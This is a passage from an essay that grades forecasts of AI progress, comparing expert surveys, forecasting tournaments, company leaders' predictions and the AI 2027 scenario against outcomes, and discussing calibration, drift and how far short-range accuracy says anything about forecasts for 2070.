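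The last row of the table makes the 2016 researchers look less accurate than they did in 2023. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. If even a few of those proofs hold up and belong in top journals, the 2016 forecast was forty years too late. Alexander could not have found this error in 2023, because until an event happens, a forecast of it can only be shown to be too early.

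### When has AI reached a milestone?

Alexander calls his own grading hard and subjective. For instance, no computer had entered the World Series of Poker, but a program called Pluribus had beaten professional players, including a former champion. All three judges counted the poker milestone as met on that basis.

Other rulings could easily have gone differently. Alexander ruled that AI could not yet translate as well as a fluent amateur. The 2016 researchers had predicted that it would in 2023, so a judge more generous to the AI could have counted this apparent failure as a perfect forecast. He also ruled that AI could not yet read a passage aloud in a voice indistinguishable from a person's. The researchers had predicted this ability for 2026, so a more generous ruling here would have meant their forecast was too late.

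The most valuable results can take the longest to confirm. In September 2026, AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd notes that mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof formally. A forecast that AI would solve one in 2026 might therefore not be confirmed until 2029.

A fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey already think AGI exists, so people may disagree about whether a forecast of AGI "by 2030" was right. They will probably disagree even more about forecasts of superintelligence.

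### Short-range forecasts with scores

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these disputes by fixing the rules in advance. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a set of AI questions on Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every outcome in the range as equally likely. On a scale where that guess scores zero, the forecasts averaged 0.7, compared with 2.2 for similar questions across Metaculus. AI seems to be harder to forecast than most subjects, or the questions may have attracted less effort.

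On average, the forecasters predicted neither too much progress nor too little, because they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. One covered the world's top supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations.

Since then, forecasters have badly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. A Google DeepMind system reached that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave AI a 7% to 20% chance of doing as well as it did, and the experts gave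 it 21% to 44%.

The institute's newer expert panel has made the same kind of mistake:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Experts: about 14% | 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
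| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(Todd gives the higher LiveCodeBench Pro score, for the end of 2025. Either score is more than double the experts' forecast.)

The time-horizon forecast suggests where some of these errors came from. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened that survey on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's trend since 2019 but is much slower than the trend since 2024. They seem to have treated the faster pace as temporary. That was a reasonable guess, but a model nearly reached their year-end figure before the survey closed.

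The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are aggressive, graded the predictions for 2025 in its *AI 2027* scenario and concluded that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, its estimate was about 75%. The scenario runs for roughly 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace it would finish in mid-2029, and at 75% in late 2028. These dates are too early if the second half of the scenario, in which AI automates its own research, is harder than the first.

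### Who has been closest?

In October 2026, Todd compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and AI experts by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they said would happen in six months mostly took six to eighteen.

Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 40% a year early. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. He says he erred partly because he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had also measured gains in benchmark scores in percentage points when he should have measured them as ratios. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so a similar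 gain would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly all forecasters. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in about 2054. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of the experts were much more optimistic than the median, putting the chance above 81%, while another quarter put it below 30%.

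Company leaders did much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Musk said in June 2026 that AI smarter than people in every way was probably "not more than a year or two away", according to NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways*.

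Both records could be fair. A leader whose prediction comes true six months late gets no credit in a list of hits and misses, but is still more accurate than an expert whose forecast was three years too late. According to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026), Amodei said in January 2026 that Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code themselves and only edited what Claude wrote. So his prediction about code was nearly right for his own company, though wrong for the world. He added that a model might do everything software engineers do within 6 to 12 months, which means by January 2027 at the latest. Todd's comparison suggests allowing three times as long, which would move that date to January 2029.

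Musk's prediction is harder to excuse as slightly early, because nobody knows how far away a machine smarter than any human still is. A leader who reliably predicts the next product can still be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive.

### Who keeps the score?

Most people who grade these forecasts have a stake in the result. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on reducing the risks of AI, and he had already argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. Alexander later helped write *AI 2027*. Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on AI safety, helped fund both the Metaculus tournament and the expert panel.

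This doesn't make their numbers wrong, and Todd and the AI Futures Project have both published results that reflect badly on themselves. But scorers also choose which questions to count. Benchmarks are easy to score, and AI has improved fastest on them. Someone who graded only predictions about the wider economy would get a different result. Todd says most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

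The misses may also not be separate errors. Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts see them as one big error, because a model that gets better at mathematics usually gets better at programming too. Ten unrelated events that each have a 5% chance will almost never all happen, but if one underlying cause with a 5% chance produces all ten, they will all happen 5% of the time, and a good forecaster may just have been unlucky.

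Other experts suspect that the superforecasters' usual method, relying on how often similar events happened in the past, fails for AI. The most accurate forecasters of AI progress started from a theory that making models bigger would keep improving them. It is too early to know whether that theory will keep working.

### Testing a forecast for 2070 today

We can't score a forecast for 2070 yet, but we can test it indirectly. One way is to find a question that will be settled sooner, and on which people who expect fast AI progress disagree with people who expect slow progress. Suppose the first group sees an 80% chance that by 2029 AI will choose research directions as well as good scientists do, and the second group sees a 20% chance. If it happens, someone who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should now favour the fast view by four to one. If the first group also sees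 a 95% chance of superintelligence by 2070 and the second group sees a 35% chance, this person's own estimate rises from 65% to 83%.

A forecasting question can't help us decide between the two views if both predict the same answer. Many benchmark questions are now close to this, because sceptics such as Naam already expect high scores and doubt that they mean much for real work. METR has begun to run tests of judgement, which would distinguish between the two views better.

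Forecasts should also agree with each other. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked to name the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of learning to classify unfamiliar images said 2020, while those asked for the chance by 2026 also said 50%. Both answers can be right only if AI had no chance of first learning to do this between 2020 and 2026. Such checks can expose careless answers, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

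Calibration is a harder test. Events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. Even if forecasters in the 2022 survey had given all 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by June 2023, only about three should have arrived. At least eight did, which is a bad result even allowing for the fact that progress on one milestone often comes with progress on others.

Another test is whether forecasts drift in a predictable direction. A forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year should give an earlier date now. But predictable drift in the date isn't always a mistake. If someone always thinks superintelligence has a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next year, their median will always be about 20 years away. The median date then moves a year later every year, even though their forecasts are reasonable.

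What shouldn't drift is the chance of arrival by a fixed date. At the start of 2027 this person gives a 50% chance by the end of 2046. If nothing happens that year, the figure falls to about 48%. If superintelligence arrives, it jumps to 100%. A small fall is very likely and a large rise is unlikely, and the two balance:

0.034 × 100% + 0.966 × 48.2% ≈ 50%

Most published records contain only medians, so we can apply this test only roughly. In the four AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier each time, by 1, 13 and 5 years. Three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence of drift. But when another team resurveyed researchers in 2019, the researchers' forecast date was 14 years later than before.

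Metaculus users have moved their forecasts both earlier and later. According to Alexander, their date for weakly general AI started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and fell again in April 2022, when Google published a large model that mostly confirmed what researchers already believed. Forecasts moved later again during 2025. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* gives a better reason for that change: models trained to reason about mathematics and code had not become equally good at messier work. By late 2026 the dates were moving earlier again.

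These records show that a median forecast can move by a decade or more without much new evidence, so a precise year deserves little trust. But they do not justify shifting today's forecasts earlier or later by a standard number of years.

### From two years to forty

Prieto found that forecasts were not clearly less accurate on questions that took about two years to resolve than on those that resolved within a year. That is encouraging, but two years is a small part of the time until 2070. Astral Codex Ten reports only one known study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, and it tested people, not the AI forecasters that now match them on short-range questions.

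How much a good short-range record should count in longer forecasts depends on what is still needed to build superintelligence. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish hard work from new insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of known work will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. If superintelligence needs only more chips, data and engineering, forecasters who have been right about the past two years deserve some trust about the next ten. If it needs an idea that nobody has had, we can learn very little from their record. Forecasters who make the same predictions for 2028, and so get the same scores, can still disagree completely about 2070.

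Simon's generation had also seen rapid progress. Their programs solved simplified problems, but by the 1970s researchers had learned that the same methods did not work on realistic ones. Today's systems do work on realistic problems, well enough that customers pay their makers around $100 billion a year. But Simon's mistake still shows how wrong a well-informed expert can be, since chess took four times as long as he predicted. If someone who now expects superintelligence in ten years is wrong by the same factor, it will arrive in about 2066, just before today's young workers retire. The same error would turn a forecast of 2042 into 2090.
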